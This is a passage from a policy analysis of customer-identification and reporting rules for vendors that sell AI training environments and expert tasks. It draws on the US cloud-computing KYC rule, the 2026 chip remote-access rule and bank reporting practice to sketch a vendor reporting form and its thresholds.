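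The paper also warns that developers could avoid the supply chain by secretly generating synthetic data, meaning data made by AI models. At the time, it did not consider synthetic data a viable replacement for human data. That judgement is less reliable now, since at least one developer has AI agents make environments for its own model. Developers' ability to generate their own data is a problem for any control on vendors, even if nobody copies anything.

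Dagher accepts that no rule would fully stop the flow of data to China, but argues that raising China's costs is still worthwhile. People smuggle chips too, he says, and nobody takes that as a reason to export the best ones. I think the comparison works for custom orders, because a laboratory that needs new tasks every month has to get each order past the vendor's checks, much as a smuggler has to get each shipment of chips past customs. It fails for ready-made packages, where one successful purchase may be enough for everyone. A ban could therefore end a continuing service but do little about files that have already left.

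Copying matters less if the government only wants to know who is buying, because a report filed at the time of sale stays accurate whatever happens to the data later. The authority would miss developers that use only copied material, but a company trying to build a general agent would probably need a steady supply of new tasks. It would eventually appear in a vendor's records unless it made those tasks itself.

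### What each proposal would let a government do

The table compares the proposals as their supporters state them.

| Proposal | Main aim | Trigger | Vendor's duty | Who receives the information | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, customer check | Detection, with some control of access | A developer requests certain datasets | Verify the developer's identity and disclose it | The government | None in the list of recommendations |
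| Hausenloy and colleagues, dataset reports | Detection | A vendor or developer passes a threshold | Disclose the datasets | A third-party evaluator | None in the list of recommendations |
| Hovde | Groundwork for restriction | None | None; the bureau approaches vendors | The Commerce Department, informally | None |
| Dagher, ban | Restriction | The buyer is a listed Chinese developer | Refuse the sale | Nobody routinely | Civil and criminal penalties |
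| Dagher, customer check | Restriction | Any other sale | Establish the owner and what the data will train | The vendor keeps it | Liability for ignoring obvious signs |
| McCaul | Restriction | The vendor wants US government contracts | Stop helping companies on the Pentagon's list | Nobody routinely | Loss of contracts |
| Fenkell | Restriction | The vendor supplies the US military | Serve only the US, its allies and partners | Nobody routinely | Presumably loss of military work |

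Only Hausenloy and colleagues propose routinely telling an authority about American buyers as well as Chinese ones, so theirs is the only proposal that clearly serves the aim of detection. Their customer check by itself would produce only a list of names and datasets. To learn who was building a general agent, the evaluator would need permission to combine reports from different vendors, and someone in government would need to receive its conclusions.

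Dagher would have vendors ask customers what they are training, which is more useful to know than their names. But he wants this information mainly to stop listed developers from buying through someone else, and his proposal does not require vendors to send it to anyone. OpenAI's answers, for example, would stay in its vendors' files unless investigators had a reason to ask for them. Requiring vendors to file the answers regularly would make the proposal useful for detection as well, although an emergency law about foreign threats may be a poor basis for collecting reports on sales between two American companies.

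Hovde's approach might tell officials more about the market, but mostly about its foreign side, and vendors could decline to talk. McCaul and Fenkell ask only where the customer comes from or whether it is on a list. A vendor could meet either standard and still sell environments for every office job to a secretive American start-up without any official learning of it.

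## The cloud-computing rule that serves as the model

Cloud providers supply AI developers with computing power, and the US government has already drafted customer checks for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that train large AI models. The rule does not appear to have taken effect, but it is the most detailed model for data vendors. It defines who counts as an owner and sets how soon a seller must report, among other practical matters that the proposals for data vendors leave open.

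### From hackers to large models

The rule began as a measure against hacking. Foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack, and move to new ones before investigators can obtain the records. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not know who their customers are. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice from the department, requested public comment on how to carry out the order and received 21 comments.

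AI training entered the discussion later. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud providers should check their largest customers. Few customers need as much computing power as it takes to train a leading model, so a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone else. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

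Egan and Heim also thought that cloud access was easier to control than chips. A manufacturer loses control of a chip after selling it, whereas a cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time. They wanted the scheme to serve both the restriction aim, by closing gaps in export controls, and the detection aim, by warning the government of sudden advances in AI.

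On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which added two duties to the planned rule. Providers would have to report foreign customers that train large models and make their foreign resellers check identities too. The order separately required American developers training the largest models to report to the government themselves, so the cloud rule, published the following January, did not have to cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

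### Identifying the customer

The rule defines a provider as any US person that offers "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which customers can run software of their choice. The definition covers free trials and American companies that resell other providers' services, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. The Bureau estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure counts the main providers, and the upper figure adds every American telecommunications reseller, although the Bureau expected that most resellers do not sell cloud services.

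Each provider would write its own customer identification program. It would first have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, in which case the rule would not apply to the account. Otherwise, the provider would have to collect names, addresses, contact details, the source of payment and the IP addresses the customer logs in from. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

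The provider must verify this information before it opens the account. It can use documents, other methods or both, but it must form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. Its program must state when it would refuse an unverified customer and when it would allow restricted use while it keeps checking. The provider must keep the records for at least two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it.

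The provider keeps the customer records. Each year it sends the Commerce Department a certification that describes its program, gives the number of foreign accounts it has not verified, and lists its foreign resellers. Investigators could therefore ask a provider who was behind a particular account, but the Department would not receive a list of customers.

The rule defines beneficial owners as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it, which leaves a gap that matters for AI laboratories. If the Singapore company belongs to a large listed laboratory in which nobody holds 25%, the provider might record a local manager as the person in control without recording the laboratory's name. A subsidiary incorporated in Delaware and run by managers in California might avoid the checks altogether, because American companies and people located in the United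 States count as US persons. Much would depend on the meaning of "substantial control", on which the Bureau asked for comments.

Foreign resellers would have to run identification programs that meet the same standard, and the American provider would be responsible for ensuring they did. If the provider learned that a reseller had no working program, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem.

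### Reporting a training run

A provider would have to report any transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large model covered by the rule, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would report to the American provider, which would pass the report on. The duty depends on the provider's "knowledge", a term from export-control law that includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A provider that deliberately avoids finding out is also treated as knowing.

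In one of the rule's examples, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and adjustments during training make the model much more capable than planned. The company must report the deal once it has reason to believe the model will meet the rule's technical conditions. In another example, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. It must report the investment if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model.

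The rule covers large models that could help with hacking, but it sets no threshold and leaves the technical conditions to later notices. Until the Department set those conditions, Executive Order 14110 supplied a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and conditions on the size of the computing cluster. 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at about 40% of their rated speed would take about 290 days to perform that many calculations.

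The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner, and state the estimated number of calculations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protects the finished model from theft and list any relevant security breaches in the past four years. It would not have to cover the model's purpose or its training data. The Department could ask follow-up questions, which the provider would have to answer within 15 days.

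The Commerce Secretary could use the rule's "special measures" to ban or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person, or by foreign persons in a particular country, but a report alone would not cut a customer off. The Secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that these customers were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, and would have to consult other departments and publish a written determination. Providers would then have at least 180 days to comply, and the measure would lapse after a year unless the Secretary extended it. Training a powerful model would not be sufficient grounds for a special measure, although the Department could recommend precautions to the provider or review the transaction under separate powers.

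The penalties come from IEEPA. A civil fine could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

### Objections to the rule

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that the definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope. The Bureau had deliberately defined the term broadly to cover the many services that hackers use, and believed the definition would include proxy services and content delivery networks, which speed up websites. This breadth makes some sense for catching hackers but very little for AI, since nobody trains a large model on a proxy service. A rule for data vendors could draw the same objection if it defined them as broadly as Hausenloy and colleagues do.

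The Coalition also complained that the rule did not make clear what a provider had to do to comply. The Bureau had left the details to providers so that each could fit its program to its own customers and risks. That flexibility helps a company with thousands of small accounts, but it makes it hard for a provider to know whether its program is good enough. Data vendors have so few customers that they could follow a fixed checklist instead.

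Other critics doubted that the rule would work. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, shared the goal of stopping foreign hackers but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some comments from 2021 had already warned that hackers are skilled enough to evade identity checks. This objection is stronger for checks on hackers than for checks on AI laboratories. A hacker who needs one server for a week can use a stolen identity and card, but a laboratory that spends millions of dollars over several months has to maintain a false identity through contracts, payments and technical support.

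Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks despite their limitations, but recommended delaying the training reports until allied countries agreed to adopt matching rules. Without such rules, a foreign laboratory could avoid being reported by renting from a provider elsewhere. The same problem would arise for data vendors, and perhaps sooner, because a new vendor needs experts and software but no data centre.

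Agencies normally answer public comments when they publish a final rule, so the Bureau does not appear to have replied to any of the 2024 objections.

### What happened to the rule

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. This removed the presidential instruction for the training reports and the reseller checks, along with the provisional threshold. Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed in his first term, remained in force, so the identity checks on direct customers still had a presidential order behind them. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the rule or formally withdrawn it.

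Later bills suggest that Congress did not consider the problem solved. On 26 June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. The bill would add little if providers already had to file such reports.

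Data vendors would probably file few reports under a voluntary scheme. A vendor might report a suspicious stranger, but it has no commercial reason to report a regular customer, and AfterQuery and Surge would not tell journalists who their customers are. Legal protection for voluntary reports could still help a vendor that wanted to warn the authorities but had promised its client confidentiality.

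The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted chips as it controls shipments of them. The House passed it in January 2026. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Commerce Department then acted without either bill. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

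According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 rates at roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer between them. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

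The new rule makes part of the know-your-customer idea binding. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership, and the licence requirement depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. This test would cover the Singapore subsidiary that the 2024 definition of a beneficial owner might miss. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, so it takes into account what the computing is for as well as who the customer is.

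However, the rule serves only the restriction aim. It does not require reports on who is training large models, and American, European and Indian laboratories can rent as much computing power as they like without the Department learning of it. It also does not treat remote access itself as an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules do not cover renting out computing power. The new rule narrows that position by controlling the chips.

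Data vendors are in a different legal position, because the Bureau has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. An environment that a foreign customer downloads therefore seems to count as an export. Whether the sale also needs a licence depends on how far the export statutes reach.

### Computing power and training data compared

The cloud rule relies on features of computing power that training data mostly lacks. The table lists the main differences, using the Bureau's assumptions for cloud providers and Kourabi and Patel's market survey for environment makers.

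| Feature | Cloud computing | Environments and expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Calculations, which follow from the number of chips, their speed and the hours of use | None agreed; sellers count tasks, environments or dollars |
| What the seller knows | How much the customer uses and when, but often not what the model is learning | Which skill the order should teach, but not how much the buyer trains on it |
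| Delivery | Continuous, so the provider can stop it midway | Complete on delivery, so the vendor can only refuse the next order |
| Copying | A chip can do only so much work at once | A buyer can run any number of copies |
| Physical site | A large data centre | An ordinary hard drive can be enough |
| Sellers | About 25 main providers, with four dominant | More than 35 specialists, plus the large vendors |
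| Customers | 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year per provider that need checks | One to three in total for most specialists |

The hardest problem is that environments have no standard unit of size. A cloud provider can estimate the size of a training run from its own billing records, and an authority can compare runs at different providers. But at Foody's prices of $50 to $10,000 per task, a $1 million order for environments could contain 20,000 tasks or 100. Tasks also differ in how much they improve a model, so any threshold for data vendors would be much cruder than one based on the number of calculations.

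Data vendors know things that cloud providers usually don't. A cloud provider would report that a customer used 10<sup>26</sup> calculations between March and December. A vendor could tell the authority that the same customer had ordered tasks in accounting, contract law and customer support. It would take both reports to give a good picture of a general agent in development, by showing that someone was training a large model and which jobs it was being trained to do.

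Vendors' reports could also reveal training that falls below a computing threshold. Mercor's experiment on professional tasks used about $500,000 of computing. If that paid for H100s at $2 an hour, the run took roughly 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, less than half a percent of the provisional threshold. The model still improved a great deal at corporate law. A cloud rule would miss this kind of training unless it also counted the computing used to train the original model. This is probably the best reason to consider checks on data vendors even if the government already monitors computing power.

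### Which parts would carry over

The identity checks carry over best to data vendors, which could collect the same information before signing a contract, verify it the same way and keep it for the same two years. The main change would be to define an owner by the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, as in the November 2026 test, because this fits AI laboratories better than a 25% stake. For the detection aim, the vendor would need to record the parent's name as well as its country.

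The checks would also be cheap, but the paperwork would be expensive. By the Bureau's lower estimates, a cloud provider would spend about $11,000 to understand the rule and set up a program, $6,600 a year to update and certify it, and $39 to check each new customer. An environment maker with three customers would pay $117 to check them and more than fifty times as much each year to maintain the program. Small vendors could instead file a list of their customers, which would cost less and tell the authority more than a description of their procedures.

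The "knowledge" standard is useful too, since it puts into legal terms Dagher's idea that a vendor should be liable for ignoring obvious signs. But under the words "could result", vendors would have to report nearly everything, because skills a model learns in one environment carry over to others. A rule for vendors would need to name the products and order sizes it covered.

A data vendor's training report could keep the 15-day deadline and the follow-up questions, but it would need different contents because the vendor does not know how many calculations the buyer will use or when training will start. The report would have to describe what the vendor sold and which skills the material was meant to teach.

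The reseller duties depend on the provider's ability to turn off a reseller's access. A data vendor could write the same duties into a contract, but a reseller that broke them would still have the files. The vendor could only refuse to supply it again, which might not matter to a reseller that had bought a ready-made package. It would make more sense for the vendor to identify the final customer before delivering anything.

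The special measures would be the least useful part. A 180-day wait may be tolerable for cloud computing because the provider can still cut off the customer afterwards, but a laboratory that buys 50,000 tasks a month from a data vendor could receive another 300,000 in that time and keep them all. To restrict sales, a rule for data vendors would need a ban or a licence requirement that applied before delivery, as the November 2026 rule does for chips.

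Detection would require the bigger change of ending the exemption for US persons. The Biden order separately required reports from American developers, but that requirement ended with the order, so a rule for data vendors would have to cover domestic sales itself, probably under a law other than IEEPA.

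## What a vendor's report would contain

Nobody appears to have published a draft reporting form for data vendors. In the closest proposal, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that a dataset report cover the size, sources and composition of the data, how the developer filtered it, and any significant changes in the developer's data practices. They leave the thresholds to regulators. The design below is therefore only an illustration. It borrows from bank reporting and the cloud rule, and its thresholds, companies and orders are invented.

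### Four duties

Suppose Larkspur, an AI start-up, wants to buy 2,000 bookkeeping tasks from a vendor at $2,000 each. Before signing, the vendor would have to identify Larkspur, its owners and its ultimate parent. It would have to do this for every customer, however small the order, because it cannot report on a buyer it has not identified.

The vendor would also have to keep the contract, the invoices, the delivery log and whatever Larkspur wrote about its plans. These records would stay with the vendor until an investigator asked for them.

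The vendor would report any order above a threshold to the authority, even if nothing looked wrong. American banks similarly file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

The vendor would file a suspicion report if something looked wrong, whatever the size of the order and even if it turned the order down. For example, Larkspur might pay from the account of a company it had never mentioned, or refuse to name the model it was training.

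A legislature could adopt some of these duties without the others. The restriction aim requires only the identity check and records that let an inspector confirm the refusals. Detection depends on reports, mostly routine ones. A vendor has no reason to be suspicious when a well-known American laboratory orders training material for another office job, so a system that collected only reports of suspicious orders would miss the buyers that matter most for detection.

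### What the vendor knows and what it takes on trust

The table lists the fields of the illustrative form. "Known" means the vendor has the answer from its own work or paperwork, "declared" means the answer depends on the buyer's word, and "unknowable" means the vendor normally has no way to find out.

| Field | What an authority could learn | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, beneficial owners and ultimate parent | Whether the buyer is on a list, and which orders belong to one group | Declared, though the vendor can check some of it |
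| Paying party | Whether someone else is behind the purchase | Name on the account known; the payer's own backers often unknowable |
| Type of deliverable | What kind of training the buyer can do with it | Known |
| Quantity | The rough scale of the order | Known |
| Price and exclusivity | How much the buyer values the material and its secrecy | Known |
| Skills and length of the tasks | Which jobs the material teaches, and how complex they are | Known |
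| Model to be trained, and purpose | What the buyer says it is building | Declared |
| Method and amount of training | How much the material is likely to change the model | Unknowable |
| Resale rights | Whether others may receive the material | Contract terms known; actual copying unknowable |
| Later changes | Whether the buyer's needs or owners have changed | New orders known; new owners declared; reuse in later models unknowable |

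The first field would take the most work. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would specify what banks must collect about each beneficial owner, as Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports. With a similar list, each vendor would not have to design its own questionnaire. But the answers have become harder to check. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that FinCEN ended ownership reporting for US companies in August. If Larkspur is a Delaware company, the authority can no longer count on having a federal filing to compare with what Larkspur told the vendor.

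The report would state the type of deliverable, which could be an environment, an expert task, a verifier or recorded work. Recorded work shows a specialist doing a job, so that a model can learn to imitate it. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories trailing the leaders tend to prefer training by imitation, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. An order for recorded work alone might therefore be a sign of a less advanced buyer. A buyer that orders only verifiers probably has its own tasks.

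The form should have the vendor count tasks and list the environments separately, because the number of tasks per environment varies widely. A coding environment often holds a single task, while one copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds. A vendor that sold 300 coding environments could therefore have delivered fewer tasks than one that sold two office programs.

The field for task skills and length would be the most useful for detection, and vendors can fill it in reliably because they design the tasks. They could choose occupations from a fixed list and state how many programs a typical task involves and how long a specialist would need to do it. These details would distinguish a thousand five-minute lookups from a thousand two-day projects.

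The largest gap in a vendor's report would be the amount of training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment maker, that laboratories spend about $2,400 on computing per task. Foody's figures for Mercor's experiment on professional tasks come to less than $300 per task. An authority that tried to infer the size of a training run from the number of tasks could easily be wrong by a factor of eight.

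A vendor's form should be short, with every field compulsory, because a longer form would not necessarily produce more knowledge. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the 57-field form that banks file for large cash transactions. Banks complained about having to fill in some optional fields, and only 41% of the forms included the customer's industry code. An estimated 75% of law-enforcement agencies rarely or never used that code, while 94% used account numbers at least occasionally. Investigators mostly want details that let them match one record with another, so a vendor's form should include a standard company number for the customer's ultimate parent.

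### Where to set the threshold

An authority could base the threshold for routine reports on the contract's value, the number of tasks or the type of capability. The table applies one invented threshold of each kind to four invented orders. The prices run from $50 a task, the bottom of Foody's range, to $20,000, a price that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees called rare.

| Order | Price | Over $5 million? | Over 10,000 tasks? | Listed capability? |
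|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customer-support tasks at $1,000 | $1 million | No | No | No |
| 600 difficult legal tasks at $10,000 | $6 million | Yes | No | No |
| 40,000 simple tasks at $50 | $2 million | No | Yes | No |
| 50 tasks in AI research at $20,000 | $1 million | No | No | Yes |

The first order meets none of the three tests, although it is the same size as the dataset Mehta and colleagues used to improve a model at customer support and at unrelated work. To catch orders of that size, a regulator would need a threshold well below $5 million.

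Contract value is the easiest test to apply because every contract has a price. But exclusivity distorts it by multiplying the price of the same material by four or five. A set that sells for $1.2 million without exclusivity would cost $4.8 million to $6 million with it, so a buyer might be reported for wanting secrecy while a competitor with identical data was not. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions dates from 1972, and GAO calculates that it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had risen with inflation. That higher threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. The price of training data is much less stable than the value of cash, so an authority would have to review its threshold every year or two.

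The number of tasks is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a language model as an agent, started with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments and kept about 2,000 after removing unsuitable ones, including tasks that the model always or never solved. A vendor could also easily avoid a threshold based on task count by joining ten short tasks into one long one.

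A capability test works best for narrow dangers. An authority could list areas such as cyberattacks, hazardous biology and AI research, and require a report on any order for tasks in them, however small. It would have to update the list, and vendors would need examples, since a task about repairing insecure software could also teach a model to attack it. General agents are harder to cover with a list. Their developers differ from other customers in buying many ordinary skills at once, usually from several vendors.

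The best combination is probably a low threshold for a customer's total purchases over a year, with no minimum for a few listed capabilities. This trade is small enough for the authority to handle the resulting reports, although the same rule would produce too many in banking. If 35 specialist environment makers each had three customers and reported on all of them every quarter, they would file 420 reports a year. The large vendors would add more, especially if ordinary companies become major buyers, as Mercor expects. The authority could raise the threshold if that happens.

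### Three orders of $4 million

Suppose instead that the law sets a reporting threshold of $5 million per contract. Larkspur buys its bookkeeping tasks from one vendor, then contract-law tasks from a second and copies of email, calendar and spreadsheet programs from a third, for $4 million each. All three vendors identify Larkspur correctly and keep perfect records, but none of them files a report, so the authority does not learn that one start-up has spent $12 million on training material for three kinds of office work.

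When a customer splits orders among several data vendors, nobody has broken the law or necessarily tried to avoid it. Banks treat splitting cash deposits to stay below $10,000 as suspicious and must report it. But spreading orders over several vendors is normal in the data trade, so it would not arouse suspicion even if the vendors knew of one another's contracts.

Lowering the threshold to $3 million would catch these orders, but Larkspur could have bought the same material from six vendors for $2 million each. To add such orders together, the authority needs a filing from every vendor, including those with small contracts, and the filings must cover the same period and use the same categories. Vendors must also identify the customer in the same way, because Larkspur might sign one contract itself and use subsidiaries for the others. The authority also needs to know if one vendor resells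 another's environments, or it will count the same material twice.

Banks' experience suggests that the rules for adding up sales should be simple. Since 1987, American banks have had to combine cash transactions that they know are by or for the same person on the same day. Many told GAO that this was a major difficulty. One large bank collected details from anyone handling as little as $500 in case later transactions took that person over the reporting limit, and another described combined reports that named more than 750 parties. A data vendor could avoid most of this difficulty by adding up only what it invoices to each ultimate parent. The authority would combine the totals from different vendors.

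The authority could collect reports in two steps. Each quarter, every vendor would submit one line per customer with the parent company's number, the amount invoiced and the occupations covered. If the invoices for one parent company totaled more than $5 million over a year, the authority would ask each vendor involved for the full form. Small vendors would then complete the full form only for customers whose purchases across all vendors were large.

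Even these short filings would take time. An environment maker with three customers would submit twelve lines a year, and banks' suspicious-activity reports give a rough range for the hours involved. FinCEN estimated that each report takes a bank 1.98 hours, while banks themselves put it at 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. If each line took as long as one of those reports, the vendor would spend about 24 hours a year by FinCEN's estimate and 257 hours, or more than six working weeks, by the banks' estimate. The true figure should be near the lower end, since the vendor would copy most of each line from an invoice.

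Identifying the customer might cost as much as reporting on it. *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (regreport.info, 2020) summarises a 2020 GAO study of eleven banks, in which identity checks made up 29% of compliance costs and reporting 28%. The burden was heavier for smaller banks. It would also be heavier for a start-up of 15 people than for Mercor, because both would have to learn the same rules. An authority could reduce the difference by providing a free online form that looks up the parent's company number.

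An authority could put the orders together in three other ways. The simplest is to make Larkspur report its own purchases, since only Larkspur knows all of them. Hausenloy and colleagues would require developers as well as vendors to report. One filing from Larkspur would replace three, but an authority that relied on it would miss any buyer that didn't report, and might have no power over a foreign one. Vendors' filings would then be most useful for checking the buyers' own.

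Alternatively, the authority could send a name to every vendor and ask for matching orders, as FinCEN does with banks. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 people and companies, which produced 64,259 positive responses. With a few dozen vendors, such a search might take days. It suits the restriction aim well because the authority already has a list of names. It would not have helped with Larkspur because nobody had heard of it.

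Vendors could also share information with each other. More than 7,200 American financial institutions have registered to share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, but only about 65,500 suspicious-activity reports, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2025. Data vendors would have less reason to share, because a competitor that learned what Larkspur was buying, and at what price, would try to win the next order.

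### Would suspicion reports be of any use?

American financial institutions filed 21.5 million reports on large cash transactions in fiscal 2025 and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Critics say that banks file many of the suspicious-activity reports defensively, to protect themselves from punishment. Richards, an expert quoted by Thomson Reuters, says that regulators have penalised institutions for missing or late suspicious-activity reports, but that he has never heard of a penalty for filing too many.

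No official figure exists for the share of suspicion reports that investigators use. According to the ABA Banking Journal, GAO found that law-enforcement agencies largely do not collect this information. The closest substitute comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group that wants lighter rules. Among banks that kept track in 2017, a median of 4% of suspicion reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This figure probably understates how often investigators use the reports, since they can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

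The tax authority's criminal investigators provide better evidence. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report from a financial institution or other filer, and 89.3% of those began with a suspicion report. Suspicion reports therefore started about one investigation in ten, but about 71% of the investigations had a suspicion report on file about the main suspect. So the reports are useful far more often for learning about someone already under investigation than for finding someone new.

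The Cato Institute (2026) concludes that bank reports lost value for the fourth year in a row. But it overstates the contribution of cash reports by saying they started 9.2% of tax investigations. FinCEN's 9.2% is a share of the 11.7% subset of investigations, so cash reports started only about 1% of the total.

Cash reports, which banks file whether or not anything looks wrong, have a weak record. From 2014 to 2023, agencies accessed only 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal, although some agencies also have copies in their own systems. An estimated 90% of agencies told GAO that they could have used suspicion reports instead, though about a quarter would have worked less efficiently. Routine reports from data vendors need not have the same weakness, because they would be used differently. Most cash reports are about grocers, restaurants and other businesses of no interest to the police,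 and investigators look up the few names they need. An authority interested in general agents would want to read every vendor's filing, because the filings together would show how the whole market was developing.

Data vendors could not file nearly as many reports as banks do. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, averaging roughly 14 suspicion reports each a year. Forty vendors filing at the same rate would produce 560 a year, and a small office could manage even ten times that number. The volume could grow if vendors used AI to write their reports. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in banks' filings and warns that they may add noise.

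Small vendors are more likely to report too little. A bank with a million customers risks almost nothing commercially by reporting one of them, but an environment maker with two customers risks half its business. If investigators then contact the customer it reported, that customer will easily guess who reported it. Mercor or Surge might well report too much, because they have larger legal departments and more to lose from a fine.

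Clear triggers would help with both problems. The law could require a report when the payment comes from a company the customer has not disclosed, or when the customer refuses to identify its parent or asks the vendor to remove its name from the paperwork. A vendor could then tell its customer that the law required the report. The authority should also tell vendors which reports it found useful. FinCEN cannot do this properly for banks because the agencies that use the banks' reports give it so little information.

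### What "office assistant" leaves out

The form would include a signed statement identifying the model and its purpose. Larkspur might honestly write that it is building an office assistant, but the authority would still know little about how general the finished agent will be. Surge's and Mercor's experiments suggest that skills carry over from one job to another.

*Rufus-Air* trains its model in general tool use before the other agent stages, because those stages require a model that can already use tools. One of the practice tasks is to make a playlist of an artist's most popular songs in an imitation music service. A company that bought this environment could truthfully report that it was building a music assistant, and also use the environment as the first step towards an agent for any purpose.

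The model that Mehta and colleagues trained on customer support became more dependable as well as more capable. They tested it on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that range from grading coursework to managing servers, with three runs before training and three after. The number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. The gains were largest on tasks structured like customer support, such as those that involve looking up data in several steps and following constraints. This is another reason for the form to describe how tasks are structured as well as which occupation they come from.

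The effect can extend beyond office work. In *AgentMercury*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in simulated businesses from 14 industries, without using any of the tests they later gave it. Its score rose from 45.9 to 56.0 on a mathematics competition and from 36.6 to 44.0 on programming problems. A larger version barely improved at the mathematics, where it already scored 91, but rose from 31.1 to 42.5 on a test of calling software functions. Results in the intended field were less consistent, and the small model's score on one group of customer-service tasks fell from 9.2 to 5.6.

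Jeong and Yoon did not compare this with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on other material, so the business content may not have caused the improvement in mathematics. The cause matters little to the authority, because a buyer who truthfully declared "business software" would still have ended up with a model better at competition mathematics and, on that one measure, worse at customer service.

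A signed statement is still worth having because prosecutors could use it against Larkspur if it lied about the model or its parent. This matters most for the restriction aim. For detection, the form should replace the open question about purpose with narrower questions, such as whether the buyer will put this material into a model that it also trains for other occupations, and which existing model it will start from. A company making only a legal assistant could usually answer no to the first question, while a laboratory building a general agent would have to answer yes or lie.

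The authority could also compare the answers Larkspur gave to different vendors. Larkspur might tell its first vendor that it was building a bookkeeping assistant, its second a legal assistant, and its third an office assistant. If all three forms named the same model, the authority would know that Larkspur was training one agent for all of that work.

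## Trade secrets, client confidentiality and compelled disclosure

The main objection to vendor reports is that competitors might obtain them. If an authority could tell from three vendors' forms that Larkspur was training one agent for several office jobs, a competitor could too. A list of recent orders shows where a laboratory's current model is weak and what its successor is meant to do better. A competitor that learned in March of an order for 3,000 insurance-underwriting tasks could commission similar tasks in April, well before the laboratory released the finished model.

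The laboratories act as if this risk is real. Several largely stopped using Scale after Meta bought a stake in it, and some pay much more for exclusivity. Hovde points out that a vendor may also know about a laboratory's systems and research methods, so it could reveal more than the laboratory's orders.

The vendor would have to report secrets that often belong to the client. Larkspur would have no control over what the vendor wrote and might not know that a report existed. If the authority later planned to release the report, the vendor would have less reason than Larkspur to challenge the release in court. Pooling the reports would increase the risk, because the authority would hold the plans of all the large laboratories in one place.

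### What makes an order a trade secret

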